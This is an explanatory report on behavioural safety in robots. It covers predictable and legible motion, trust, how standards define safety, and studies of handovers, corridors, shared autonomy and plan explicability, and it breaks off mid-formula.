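# Behavioural safety in robots: predictable behaviour, trust and the cost of deviations

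## What behavioural safety means and how it differs from preventing injury

Behavioural safety in robotics concerns how a robot acts around people and whether they can tell what it will do next. Suppose a robot arm in a hospital is bringing a cup of water to an elderly patient. Halfway across the bed it pauses, swings a little to the left, pauses again, and continues. The patient reaches out, pulls back, then leans forward to try again, unsure whether the arm will hand over the cup or put it on the table. The arm has not touched the patient, and it has stayed within every force and speed limit its designers set for frail people.

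Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) discuss a cup handover of this kind in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They point out that an arm can do its job correctly without revealing whether it will hand the cup over or set it down, and that a moment's hesitation may mean caution, yielding, replanning or failure. The patient cannot tell which. The problem is in the patient's mental model, a person's working picture of what the robot can do, what it is trying to do and how it will act. Behaviour that departs from what people expect is a deviation, even if the robot finishes its task.

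In this report, behavioural safety is the extent to which a robot acts in ways people can anticipate, understand and rely on appropriately, so that its behaviour does not itself create risk. Physical safety means keeping injury from contact, force, falls and other physical hazards within accepted limits. Functional safety means preventing harm from hardware or software failures in safety-related functions. All three differ from perceived safety, which is how safe a person feels near a robot, since a patient may feel at ease beside a robot arm whose movements nobody can predict.

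Physical safety and predictability can come apart in either direction, which gives four cases.

| | People can predict the robot | People cannot predict the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Within physical limits** | A force-limited arm brings the cup to the same spot at the same pace and holds it there until the patient takes it. | The hospital arm above pauses and changes direction on the way. |
| **Outside physical limits** | A factory arm swings a heavy casting through the same arc every cycle, hard enough to break a bone. | A stopped machine starts again when the power returns, while a technician has a hand inside it. |

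Workers often manage well around the factory arm because they know where it will be and stay out of the way, but this doesn't protect a visitor or someone who trips. The hospital arm poses the opposite problem, which a check of forces and speeds won't detect. A force limit caps the force the arm can apply to the patient, but the patient can still lean too far over the bed rail.

### Functional, physical and behavioural safety as layers

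*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains historically how these kinds of safety came to coexist. It covers embodied AI, meaning systems with learned intelligence that perceive, decide and act in a continuous loop with their surroundings.

Functional safety came with industrial robots. Engineers asked what would happen if a sensor, a relay or a piece of software failed, listed the hazards, assigned each safety-related function a required level of integrity and built in backups. Physical safety developed with collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Once contact became routine, engineers needed to know how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take, and they needed controllers that yield on contact. Behavioural safety is the newest stage. Feng and colleagues trace it to autonomous vehicles and now see it as pressing for robots that run on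 large AI models. Even when every component works, such a robot can be dangerous because of what it decides to do in an open world that it sees only in part. Methods for behavioural safety include monitoring the robot while it runs and assembling a structured argument that it is safe. Feng and colleagues call it the least codified of the three.

They also insist that the stages are "cumulative rather than substitutive". Each kind of safety prevents harm from a different source, so none can replace another. In the case of the hospital arm, a well-chosen path does not protect the patient if a brake fails, and a working brake does not make the impact of a hard, fast gripper any gentler. Even a soft gripper moving at an approved speed can still tip hot tea into a sleeping person's lap if the controller selects that action.

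The layers also depend on each other. In one example from Feng and colleagues, an attacker's laser pulse corrupts a sensor reading, the perception software detects an obstacle that is not there, and the robot brakes hard. A person walking close behind sees the robot stop suddenly for no visible reason. The deviation is behavioural, but its cause is in the sensor, so improving how the robot is designed to behave around people would not fix it.

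### An unsettled term

Writers use "behavioural safety" in different senses. Feng and colleagues use it for hazards that arise from the robot's own decisions. The self-driving car company Waymo (2020) had already used it in much the same way, for its vehicles' driving decisions and behaviour on the road, as one of five safety categories that also included functional safety and crash safety. This report uses the term with an emphasis on the people watching the robot, and on predictability, understandability (whether people can work out what a robot is doing, what it will do next and why) and trust.

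These meanings overlap a good deal, since a bad decision is often also a surprising one, but they can differ. In an example from *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a robot hands an uncut blueberry to an infant, who could choke on it. The decision is dangerous even if the reach is smooth and its purpose is obvious to everyone in the room. Conversely, a delivery robot may take a sensible detour that makes a nurse jump out of its way. This counts as a problem only if the definition of safety takes the nurse into account.

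The term "behavioural safety" was used in workplace safety before it was applied to robots. *Behavioural safety*, an article from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses it for programmes that define safe and unsafe acts by front-line staff, send trained observers to watch for them and give the staff feedback. The article does not discuss robots, but one of its warnings also applies to them. It says that a focus on individual operators hides the conditions that lead them to err, such as poorly designed equipment. If a worker flinches into a machine, such a programme treats the flinch as an unsafe act, whereas behavioural safety in robotics starts with what the machine did to cause it.

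### Where people's expectations fit

Researchers who agree that expectations matter still file them in different places. Sinha and colleagues write about generalist robots, which take an instruction in ordinary language together with readings from cameras and other sensors, and act on it. They sort the risks under three heads:

- **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation as it unfolds. They include the collisions and dropped objects of ordinary physical safety, and also "semantic" hazards such as the blueberry, or a blanket left on a space heater, which require knowledge of what things are and what people do with them.
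- **Misalignment** means behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, or of society, although the user meant no harm. The issue is whether the robot should do something, as opposed to whether it could.
- **Adversarial actors** are people who misuse the robot or attack its systems.

Sinha and colleagues classify human perception of safety under misalignment, alongside offensive gestures and longer-term concerns such as deception. They argue that a robot that never causes a physical or semantic hazard can still feel unsafe, either because the user could not predict its response to a command or because its inner workings are opaque. They connect this to how developers now build robots with learned policies, which are controllers trained from data to turn sensor readings and instructions into actions. Developers train the large, general policies mostly to succeed at tasks, and the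 training objective rarely includes how the resulting motion looks to a bystander.

This placement has some merit, because whether a movement is acceptable depends partly on what people want, and training is a natural place to address that. But it treats predictability as a matter of how a robot feels to people, and people also act on their misreadings. The same pause by the same arm would be classed as a physical hazard if the patient leaned out and fell, but as a matter of perception if the patient only frowned.

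Pagliarani and colleagues start from trust, which is a person's willingness to depend on the robot when the outcome is uncertain. They distinguish it from trustworthiness, which is the robot's fitness to be depended on in a given setting. The distinction matters because a charming robot can win trust without being trustworthy. They divide trustworthiness into safety, behavioural intelligibility and perceptual alignment, and regard all three as necessary.

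They define safety as keeping physical risk within bounds fitted to the task and the user, and recovering safely from disruptions. Behavioural intelligibility is whether people can anticipate the robot's actions and infer its goals. Perceptual alignment is whether people form an accurate idea of what the robot can do and what its role is. In their version of the cup handover, a humanoid with soft arms serves the patient. The safety work covers pinching, spills and falls. For intelligibility, the patient must be able to recognise where and when the handover will happen. For perceptual alignment, the designers find out how much force the patient expects from the arms and compare that with the measured force. They do this because people tend to see a soft body as gentle and safe, although softness alone does not guarantee low forces.

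Pagliarani and colleagues reserve the word "safety" for physical risk, but intelligibility and perceptual alignment together cover most of what behavioural safety means here. They do not fully separate these from physical risk, which they note may rise when a robot's operating mode is ambiguous, because people then come too close or put their hands in the wrong place.

### Why expectation is hard to formalise

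Physical safety has a compact mathematical form. Sinha and colleagues define it as the avoidance of an unsafe subset of the physical states of the robot and its environment. Let x(t) be the state at time t, which might include the arm's joint angles, its speed and the position of the patient's hand. Engineers mark out a set U of states that must not occur, such as those in which the gripper overlaps the patient's face. The requirement is then

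x(t) ∉ U for every t.

With this one-line formalism, planners can limit their search to paths that avoid U, and control methods can check at each moment that the robot can still stay outside it. The paper credits decades of progress to the formalism being so general and brief.

A force limit is a simple example. Pagliarani and colleagues write the margin of safety as ρ(t) = 1 − F(t)/F_max, where F(t) is the contact force and F_max is the largest force allowed in that situation. With an illustrative limit of 100 newtons, a push of 60 newtons leaves a margin of 0.4, and a push of 120 newtons gives −0.2, which is a violation. Choosing the limit takes judgement, because a force that an adult's forearm tolerates could injure a premature infant's head. Any guarantee made in advance also depends on the accuracy of the contact model. But once the limit is fixed, two people using the same force gauge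 will agree on whether the robot exceeded it.

U cannot be defined for "movements the patient does not expect" using physical states alone, because what is expected depends on the observer. When a nurse who has seen the handover fifty times and a patient on the first morning watch the same reach, the physical state x(t) is identical for both at every instant, but only the patient is surprised. The state would also have to include what each observer knows and is attending to, which changes over time. A week later, the patient may find the same reach unremarkable. *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the factors the state would have to include, such as whether the person is aware that a movement is coming, how mentally occupied they are and their attitude to technology.

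For this reason, Pagliarani and colleagues' proposed formula for predictability includes a model of human expectations. They suggest fitting that model to movements people demonstrate or correct. They describe the results as proxies and say that tests are needed to show how much these depend on the people sampled and the context. Sinha and colleagues face a related problem with semantic safety, because nobody can list every common-sense constraint in advance.

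Part of the formalism can be recovered by fixing the people and the setting. Kirschner and colleagues had a robot arm approach 29 participants as they worked on a quiz, recorded how often the participants startled at different speeds and distances, and used the results to set a speed cap for each distance. Such a cap again defines a set of forbidden physical states, but its boundary is based on human reactions. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) similarly extends conventional physical constraints with a criterion derived from people's perception of safety. This approach loses generality. Kirschner's participants knew that the robot was moving nearby, and it approached them from the front, so a cap based on their reactions may be wrong for a confused patient approached from the side.

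### The dispute over what counts as safety

Standards bodies have mostly reserved the word "safety" for preventing injury. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard on machine design, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". It separately defines usability, which covers whether people can easily understand a machine's functions. As a design priority, the draft ranks usability below safety and the machine's ability to do its job, and above only cost. The revision was still open for comment in the summer of 2026, with the public enquiry due to end on 14 September, according to the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

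Some roboticists make roughly the same distinction. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) treats physical safety and motion that people find fluent and acceptable as separate objectives. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of humanoid robots by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), places people's ability to anticipate and override the robots under "social intelligence".

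One practical argument for limiting "safety" to preventing injury is that injury risk can be assessed. The standards define risk as a combination of how likely an injury is and how bad it would be, so an assessor can compare two designs and reject one. Assessors have no such basis for comparing discomfort. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024), which sets out to bring psychological harm into risk analysis, treats how to define and detect discomfort as an open question. A narrow definition also keeps the word useful, because calling every puzzling pause a safety issue may draw attention away from violations of force limits. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It advises against using "safe" as a loose adjective, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet",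 because the public tends to take the word as a promise that there is no risk.

Those who want a wider usage reply that surprise and misplaced trust cause injuries, so even people who define safety as preventing injury should care about them. Kirschner and colleagues argue that a robot can be biomechanically harmless and still provoke a rapid involuntary movement, which may itself be dangerous. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) raises the same concern about care-home residents, who are so vulnerable that an unexpected fright could endanger them. People can also trust a machine too much without being surprised by it. In 2012, Waymo tested a system that drove itself on the freeway but might need the driver at a moment's notice, and found that drivers trusted it too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take over safely. Hamad et al.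 (2023), in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, acknowledge that "safety" typically refers to physical harm, but they also consider perceived safety a neglected part of the subject.

None of this evidence includes a count of injuries. Kirschner and colleagues measured startled movements, the care-home study reports what people there fear might happen, and Waymo described its own internal tests. Together they make it credible that people's expectations of a robot can lead to injury, and they show some of the steps happening, but they don't show how often injury results.

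The two sides differ less on causes than their vocabulary suggests. ISO already recognises "unexpected start-up", a start that creates risk because people did not anticipate it, and notes that even a start in the normal automatic cycle can be unexpected from the operator's point of view. The draft also requires assessors to consider a person's reflexes and awareness of risk when they estimate how likely harm is. It therefore seems better to leave the definition of harm unchanged and count surprise among the things that make harm more likely, though the draft would need some additions. Its example of reflex behaviour concerns a malfunction, incident or failure, and the hospital arm had none of these. Nor did the arm start up unexpectedly, since it was already moving. The examples are not exhaustive, so an assessor could add the case, but nothing in them prompts anyone to do so.

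The main disagreement is over whether distress that never leads to injury counts as harm. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* counts stress and discomfort as psychological harm in their own right. Under ISO's draft, they would have to amount to damage to health, and a patient's few seconds of confusion when a robot arm pauses while delivering a cup of water would hardly qualify. The arm's designers would need to examine the pause under either definition, because nobody knows whether the patient will wait or lean out over the rail when the arm stops in mid-air.

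## Movements people can anticipate and read

If a nurse has told a hospital patient that a robot arm will put a cup on the table, the patient can picture the movement in advance, and a predictable arm moves roughly as pictured. A patient who hasn't been told has to infer the purpose from the movement, and a legible arm makes that quick and easy.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, showed that when a scene is ambiguous, the movement people expect from a robot arm can conflict with the movement that makes its goal clear. They compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, as a friend would expect, and take more trouble over a note that someone else has to read. Like the scrawl, a straight reach towards one of two neighbouring cups is what an observer would expect, but for much of the way the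 arm could be heading for either cup.

### Predictability as efficiency

The formalism starts from an idea in developmental psychology called the principle of rational action: people, infants included, expect anyone or anything pursuing a goal to do so efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa represent efficiency by a cost C, a number attached to each path. C stands for what the observer expects the robot to keep low, which may differ from what its engineers programmed it to keep low. It might count distance, smoothness or closeness to obstacles. The observer predicts the cheapest path to the goal, and any path ξ gets the score

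predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ)).

With this formula, a path slightly worse than the best one is only slightly less expected. Each added unit of cost cuts the score to about 37% of what it was.

### Working back from movement to goal

Now suppose the observer does not know the goal. The arm has moved from its start S to some point Q, and there are several candidate goals G. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal given the movement so far is

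P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) · P(G).

P(G) is how likely the observer thought each goal was before the arm moved, and without any hint it is the same for all of them. The other factor is the probability of seeing this movement if G were the goal. To get it, Dragan and Srinivasa consider every path from S to G, weight each one by exp(−C), and take the share of the total weight that belongs to paths beginning with the observed piece. Summing over all possible paths is hard, so they approximate each sum using its cheapest path, a step that relies on the cost being roughly quadratic. If V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the result is

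P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]) · P(G),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity in square brackets is the size of a detour. It adds the cost so far to the cheapest way of finishing, and subtracts the cheapest way of making the whole trip. The observer in this model works out how far the arm has gone out of its way for each goal, and favours the goal with the smallest detour.

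The following example shows the arithmetic, using path length as the cost. The hand starts at (0, 0). Its true goal is at (1, 2) and a rival goal is at (−1, 2). Both are 2.24 units away, and the observer initially considers them equally likely. One path goes straight to the true goal, while the other veers right to (0.5, 0.25) and then goes straight to the goal. The table compares the paths after 0.56 units of travel, when the second reaches its corner.

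| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Position after 0.56 units | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Detour if the hand is going to the true goal | 0 | 0.14 |
| Detour if it is going to the rival | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Length of the whole path | 2.24 | 2.38 |
| Predictability, relative to the straight path | 100% | 87% |

On the straight path, the true goal has weight exp(0) = 1 and the rival exp(−0.28) = 0.76, so the true goal's probability is 1/1.76, or about 0.57. On the bent path, the weights are 0.87 and 0.53, which gives about 0.62. The bend lengthens the hand's route to either goal, but it adds much more to the rival's. It also makes the movement less expected, lowering its predictability score by 13%.

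Legibility takes this probability along the whole path and averages it, counting the early part most. If G* is the true goal and the movement lasts from time 0 to T,

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt,

where the weight f(t) could be T − t, which shrinks steadily to zero. The early part matters most because any path that reaches its goal gives the goal away in the end. At constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.61 and the bent path about 0.64.

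These differences are modest because of how the path cost is scaled. If each unit of length added ten times as much cost, the probabilities at the same two points would be 0.94 and 0.99, and the bent path's predictability would drop to 24% of the straight path's. The scale therefore reflects how strongly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses the scale to represent attention. It divides the cost by a number λ that grows as a pedestrian becomes more distracted. When λ is very large, every goal looks equally likely whatever the robot does.

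### How far to exaggerate

To generate a legible movement, Dragan and Srinivasa start with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjust it to raise its legibility score. As they do, the hand begins to swing away from the rival goal. Animators use this kind of exaggeration deliberately, but here it resulted from the optimisation without anyone programming it.

How much exaggeration helps depends on the scene. A robot needs more of it when the possible goals are close together. If three goals stand in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, exaggeration does not help, because swinging to either side would suggest an outer goal. Exaggeration can also be unsafe near obstacles. In one simulated scene, the optimisation pushed the path much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because passing there showed more clearly which of the two goals the robot was heading for.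 If the obstacle were a patient's shoulder, the planner would need a minimum distance that no gain in legibility could override.

The legibility score on its own does not stop the swing from growing. In a two-goal example with squared speed as the cost, Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable. This is possible because, in the formula for P(G | S→Q), the cost of the path so far, C(S→Q), is part of the detour for every goal and cancels out when the probabilities are made to add up to one. The modelled observer therefore assigns the same probabilities whether the robot reaches Q directly or after three loops. It only compares the listed goals with each other and cannot conclude, as real people do, that the robot is broken or doing something else.

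Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had already proposed a remedy, which they call a trust region. The planner may raise legibility only among paths whose cost stays within a limit β:

C(ξ) ≤ β.

In the reaching example, a limit of 2.3 would rule out the bent path, and a limit of 2.4 would allow it.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea online with a simulated dot moving towards one of two goals. Each participant saw one of seven paths, from the most predictable to one planned with the limit β set to 320, and stopped the video when they recognised the goal. Early correct answers earned the highest scores. In the 297 usable responses, legibility rose as the limit loosened and peaked at β = 40. They had expected it to fall after that, but it did not fall significantly.

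The way people answered suggested why. With large limits, most of them stopped the video right at the start because of the first big swing, so the test did not measure how they would have interpreted the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half of a path before guessing. They were right most often, and most confident, with β = 40. Those who saw the β = 320 path were significantly more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. Too much exaggeration can therefore make an observer doubt an inference that a smaller bend would have supported. The value 40 applies only to that task and cost function, and Dragan and Srinivasa list choosing β in a new situation as an unsolved problem.

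### The tea-order study

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested the same ideas on people who had to act on their guesses, unlike people stopping a video, who have nothing to lose by guessing early. In a mock tea shop, a two-armed robot fetched a coloured cup while a participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour, so the participant had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for before starting to collect. Each round had four orders. The third mattered most because the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

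Eighteen people aged 18 to 61 took part, only five of whom reported a technical background. After a practice round, each of them did one round with each of three kinds of motion, in an order that varied between participants:

- **Functional motion** reached the cup without hitting anything, and nothing more. It came from a standard planner that searches for a path by random sampling.
- **Predictable motion** went to the cup efficiently.
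- **Legible motion** bent away from the other cup to make the choice clear.

All the movements took the same time, so a faster robot could not explain differences in the results. However, the comparison put functional motion at a disadvantage. The planner gives a different path each time it runs, and the researchers picked the least legible of a small set to show cases where such motion happens to mislead.

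The study measured coordination time from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. On the ambiguous third order, coordination time was 33% lower with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker. Functional motion was slowest by a wide margin. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory implies for a scene with little ambiguity.

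Participants started earlier with legible motion than with predictable motion, and fifteen finished the task sooner, but the average difference in total task time was too small to rule out chance. Videos showed that some participants started early, then paused to look back at the robot and check that they had guessed right.

Participants rated functional motion below legible and predictable motion on every scale, including trust, fluency, and safety and comfort. Their ratings of legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly on any scale, and were the same for safety. When they compared the three directly, 12 of the 18 preferred legible motion. Some leaned away from the functional arm, but most worked calmly beside it and complained that it was hard to coordinate with, not that it felt dangerous. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made people trust the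 robot too much. Several participants read intentions into the functional arm's random path. One said the robot had "tricked me", and another thought it was searching before it chose.

Unexpectedly, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the motion planned to be predictable, although the legible motion took a less efficient path. Some called the legible reach natural or direct, and some described the more efficient reach as inefficient. Ratings of predictability and legibility had a correlation of .91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Part of that figure must come from functional motion, which scored badly on both, so the reversal between the other two is more informative. Dragan and colleagues concluded that people rationalise movements that make their job easier, coming to believe they would have expected them.

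In an online check, 16 people saw a movement from the practice round and were asked to imagine the reach they would expect in the test scene. They then watched both versions, without having to coordinate with the robot, and chose the predictable motion as the better match about 70% of the time. A questionnaire about predictability given after a shared task may therefore measure how easy the robot was to work with instead. Asking people what they expect before the robot moves avoids this problem.

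### Whose idea of efficiency?

The predictability score relies on the engineer's assumption about which cost function people expect the robot to follow, and that assumption may be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa found this in an earlier online experiment with 432 people, which compared a straight reach with an exaggerated one. The straight reach matched people's expectations better for a simulated dot and a human arm, but for HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, the exaggerated reach matched them at least as well.

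They then asked five people without a technical background how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so large that it would knock over the other object, and another thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected the arm to move one joint at a time. The fourth imagined HERB grasping the bottle from above, and the fifth imagined it pushing against the neighbouring object to get a grip. Each expectation made sense given what the person believed about the robot, but no single cost function would predict all five.

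One response is to learn the cost function from the observer. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan's 2015 thesis, describes recovering it from movements the observer demonstrates, which is feasible when the robot has few joints to coordinate. With many joints this becomes intractable, so the robot instead adapts the demonstrated movements to each new situation. The thesis also explores showing people how the robot moves until they learn to expect it. Early results suggested that this familiarisation helps when the robot's cost function is natural, but that it has severe limits, especially when the cost function is not natural.

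Pagliarani and colleagues go further and drop the requirement for an explicit cost. They define predictability as

M = (1/N) · log p_H(ξ | g*, s),

where p_H is the probability that people's expectations give to the path ξ, divided into N steps, when the robot's goal is g* and the situation is s. If p_H is proportional to exp(−C), the logarithm is −C plus a constant, so the older score is a special case. In general, however, p_H can be any distribution fitted to the movements that people would choose or endorse in that situation.

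Fitting a distribution addresses two weaknesses in assuming a shared, known cost function. First, people seldom have in mind a cost function that an engineer could write down, and they can find a movement natural without repeating the robot's calculations in their heads. Second, people may expect quite different movements. When Dragan and Srinivasa's participants drew the path they expected from HERB, some drew a straight line and others a curve resembling the exaggerated reach. A distribution fitted to such drawings could treat both as expected.

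Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, and a person's arm may not move like the robot's, so Pagliarani and colleagues add evidence from interventions. While the robot works, people stop or correct some of its movements and let others pass. The revised estimate multiplies a path's probability in the demonstrations by the probability that people let it proceed, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 60% of demonstrations go straight and 40% curve, but people let the robot finish 50% of its straight reaches and 90% of its curved ones. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the curved reach becomes the more expected, at about 55%. This could happen if people reach straight themselves but do not like a robot doing so near a full cup.

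Interventions are an imperfect sign of surprise, however. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sixty people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and they could push it onto a better course whenever they saw fit. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of them and 25% for the rest. People tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot needed and to give the competent one corrections it did not need. They were also more sensitive to the competent robot's poor behaviour when the arm's motion was predictable or legible. A model trained on such data could misclassify resignation as approval, which makes it especially important to follow Pagliarani and colleagues' advice and check the estimates against people's actual anticipation and surprise. They also want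 rare events reported separately, since one unexplained lunge may matter more than many smooth trials.

### Which intention people need to know

The reaching experiments rested on the assumption that people want to know the robot's destination. That may not be so in a corridor, where people meeting a robot head-on need to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a laboratory hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot repeatedly came the other way. One version of the robot made its destination legible. This was easy because an efficient path to one end of a corridor cannot be mistaken for a path to the other, so the predictable motion is also the most legible.

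The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and the robot settled on courses that would let them pass at a comfortable distance. With the destination-based robot this was 0.08 seconds, no better than the 0.28 seconds for a robot with no legibility. With robots that signalled a passing side it was between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds, and people walked more smoothly around them. Participants rated two of these robots, both of which adapted their choice of side to the person, as more competent than all the others. A third, which picked its side at random and stuck to it, also settled encounters early, but people rated it no better than the robot without legibility.

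A second group of 45 did the task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings of the robots no longer differed, but the two adaptive robots still resolved encounters about one to one and a half seconds earlier than the robot without legibility. Legible movement may help people who are barely aware of it. The adaptive robots also did more of the avoiding, so some of their advantage may come from getting out of the way. The robot that chose its side at random gives clearer evidence that signalling helps, because it often chose the side that people were not inclined to use. All of these robots moved at 0.33 metres per second, well below walking pace.

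For a cup handover, a planner could use the same formula with handover points or moments as the candidate goals instead of final destinations.

### Legibility in learned policies

The planners described so far search for a good path by calculation. Many newer robots instead use learned policies, and diffusion policies are a common kind. A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations what usable sequences of movements look like. To produce one, it starts from a random sequence and removes the randomness step by step until a usable sequence remains. If the demonstrations include both direct and roundabout reaches, the policy reproduces both.

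Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, make legibility adjustable. They generate many curved paths to each goal and rank them by how clearly they indicate that goal, from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. One diffusion model learns to generate a path at a requested level of legibility, and another turns the path into robot actions. The ranking assumes a simpler observer than Dragan and Srinivasa's. This observer judges each position by its straight-line distance from the goals, using a bell-shaped curve around each goal. With a spread of one unit, this observer would give the true goal in the worked example a probability of 0.62 on the straight path and 0.73 on the bent one. Both observer models rank the bent path higher, but they give different probabilities, so their scores are not interchangeable.

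In simulated reaching tasks, the system always reached its target, and turning up the dial steadily raised the computed legibility score. At the top setting, it roughly matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that steers a diffusion policy away from the rival goal. Both scored clearly higher than an ordinary diffusion policy. Shi and colleagues tested no human observers, so the results don't show whether people would read the movements sooner.

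Exaggerated movement wastes time when the goal is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) therefore use it only when the goal is ambiguous. They leave a trained diffusion policy unchanged and attach small add-on networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the system draws an ellipse around the route to the target. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the system treats the scene as ambiguous and uses the legible style; otherwise it uses the efficient one.

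They scored the methods in simulation, using a measure that gives higher scores for keeping away from the rival goal when the goals are close together and for taking a short path when the goals are far apart. The results below are for a robot arm reaching for one of two blocks.

| Method | Ambiguous scenes | Unambiguous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.61 | 0.43 |
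| Switching method | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Legibility Diffuser scored slightly better in ambiguous scenes and much worse in clear ones, where it continued to exaggerate its movements without benefit. But the measure includes much the same trade-off as the switching method, so it was likely to favour that method. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also showed that their system works outside simulation by running it on a real arm. It took about five seconds to compute a movement, which is a long wait for a patient holding out a hand. They have not yet run a study with human observers.

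### Showing what the robot thinks the user wants

Shared control raises a related problem, and recent work on it does include people. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what the person is reaching for and helps. Its intended users include people whose motor impairments make it tiring to steer an arm all the way. The robot acts on its guess about the user's goal and has no goal of its own to reveal. If it moves efficiently towards a tissue next to a cup, the user cannot tell which of the two it has guessed, and so keeps steering.

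Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapt legibility to this setting. Planning a whole legible path in advance is no use when the user may push the joystick in a new direction at any moment, so they score each small movement as it comes:

L = log π(a | inferred goal) − log π(a | most confusable other goal).

Here π(a | goal) is how likely a user with that goal is to make movement a. A positive L means the movement fits the inferred goal better than any alternative goal. The robot chooses the movement with the best combination of L and progress towards the goal, and a weight sets how much L counts. The robot takes more control when it is confident and close to the goal. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

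Twenty people tried this with a simulated robot, steering a dot on a screen towards one of two nearly overlapping goals. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers paused the dot and asked which goal the system had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With a medium weight on legibility they were right 96% of the time, and with a high weight 99%. As with the trust region, most of the benefit came from a moderate setting. The high weight did not improve ratings of collaboration further, and some participants found it too assertive.

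Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes eight centimetres apart. With legible assistance, their steering effort, measured by how hard they pushed the joystick, fell by 27%, and they rated the robot as much more intuitive. Reaching the box took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm no longer took the shortest route. The researchers did not pause the real arm to ask people what they thought it was doing, so the only direct evidence that users could tell what the robot had inferred comes from the on-screen test.

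A robot can also display its guess about the user's goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, gave 25 people visual or spoken feedback about the goal that an assistive arm had inferred. With this feedback, the robot's guess matched the user's intention sooner, and users made fewer corrections. Showing the probability of every possible goal did not consistently help further. Such an interface lets the arm take the shortest path, but Liu and colleagues object that it divides the user's attention between the display and the task.

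Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. Legible motion should expose the mistake sooner, which gives the user more time to react. But as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its predicted goal, the user's share of the combined movement falls from 60% to as little as 20%. Someone who wants the tissue but sees the arm heading for the cup would therefore have the least power to redirect it when the error is most obvious. Pushing the other way should lower the robot's confidence and return some control to the user, but nobody has measured how long that takes.

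## Plans people can make sense of, and signals that fill the gaps

People can understand each of a robot's movements and still be puzzled by their order. Suppose a hospital robot has to bring a patient a cup of tea and a tablet computer, and it sets off with the cup balanced on top of the tablet. A nurse could tell what each reach was for but not why the robot was doing the job this way.

To the nurse, the robot's plan lacks explicability, which is how close a plan is to the one a person would expect from the robot. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea for task plans, sequences of actions such as picking up, carrying and putting down, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. Expectations about plans are harder to model than expectations about single movements. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing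 Distance from Expected Behavior* that many tasks have no widely accepted equivalent of the straight reach.

### Measuring the distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues start from two models. The robot's model lists the actions it can take, what has to be true before each one, what each one changes and what it costs. The person's model of the robot has the same form, but it holds what the person believes about those things. Each model has its own cheapest plan for the same task, and the robot's cheapest plan may look odd to someone reasoning with the other model. An explicable plan π reaches the goal while keeping this sum low:

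c(π) + D(π, π_H),

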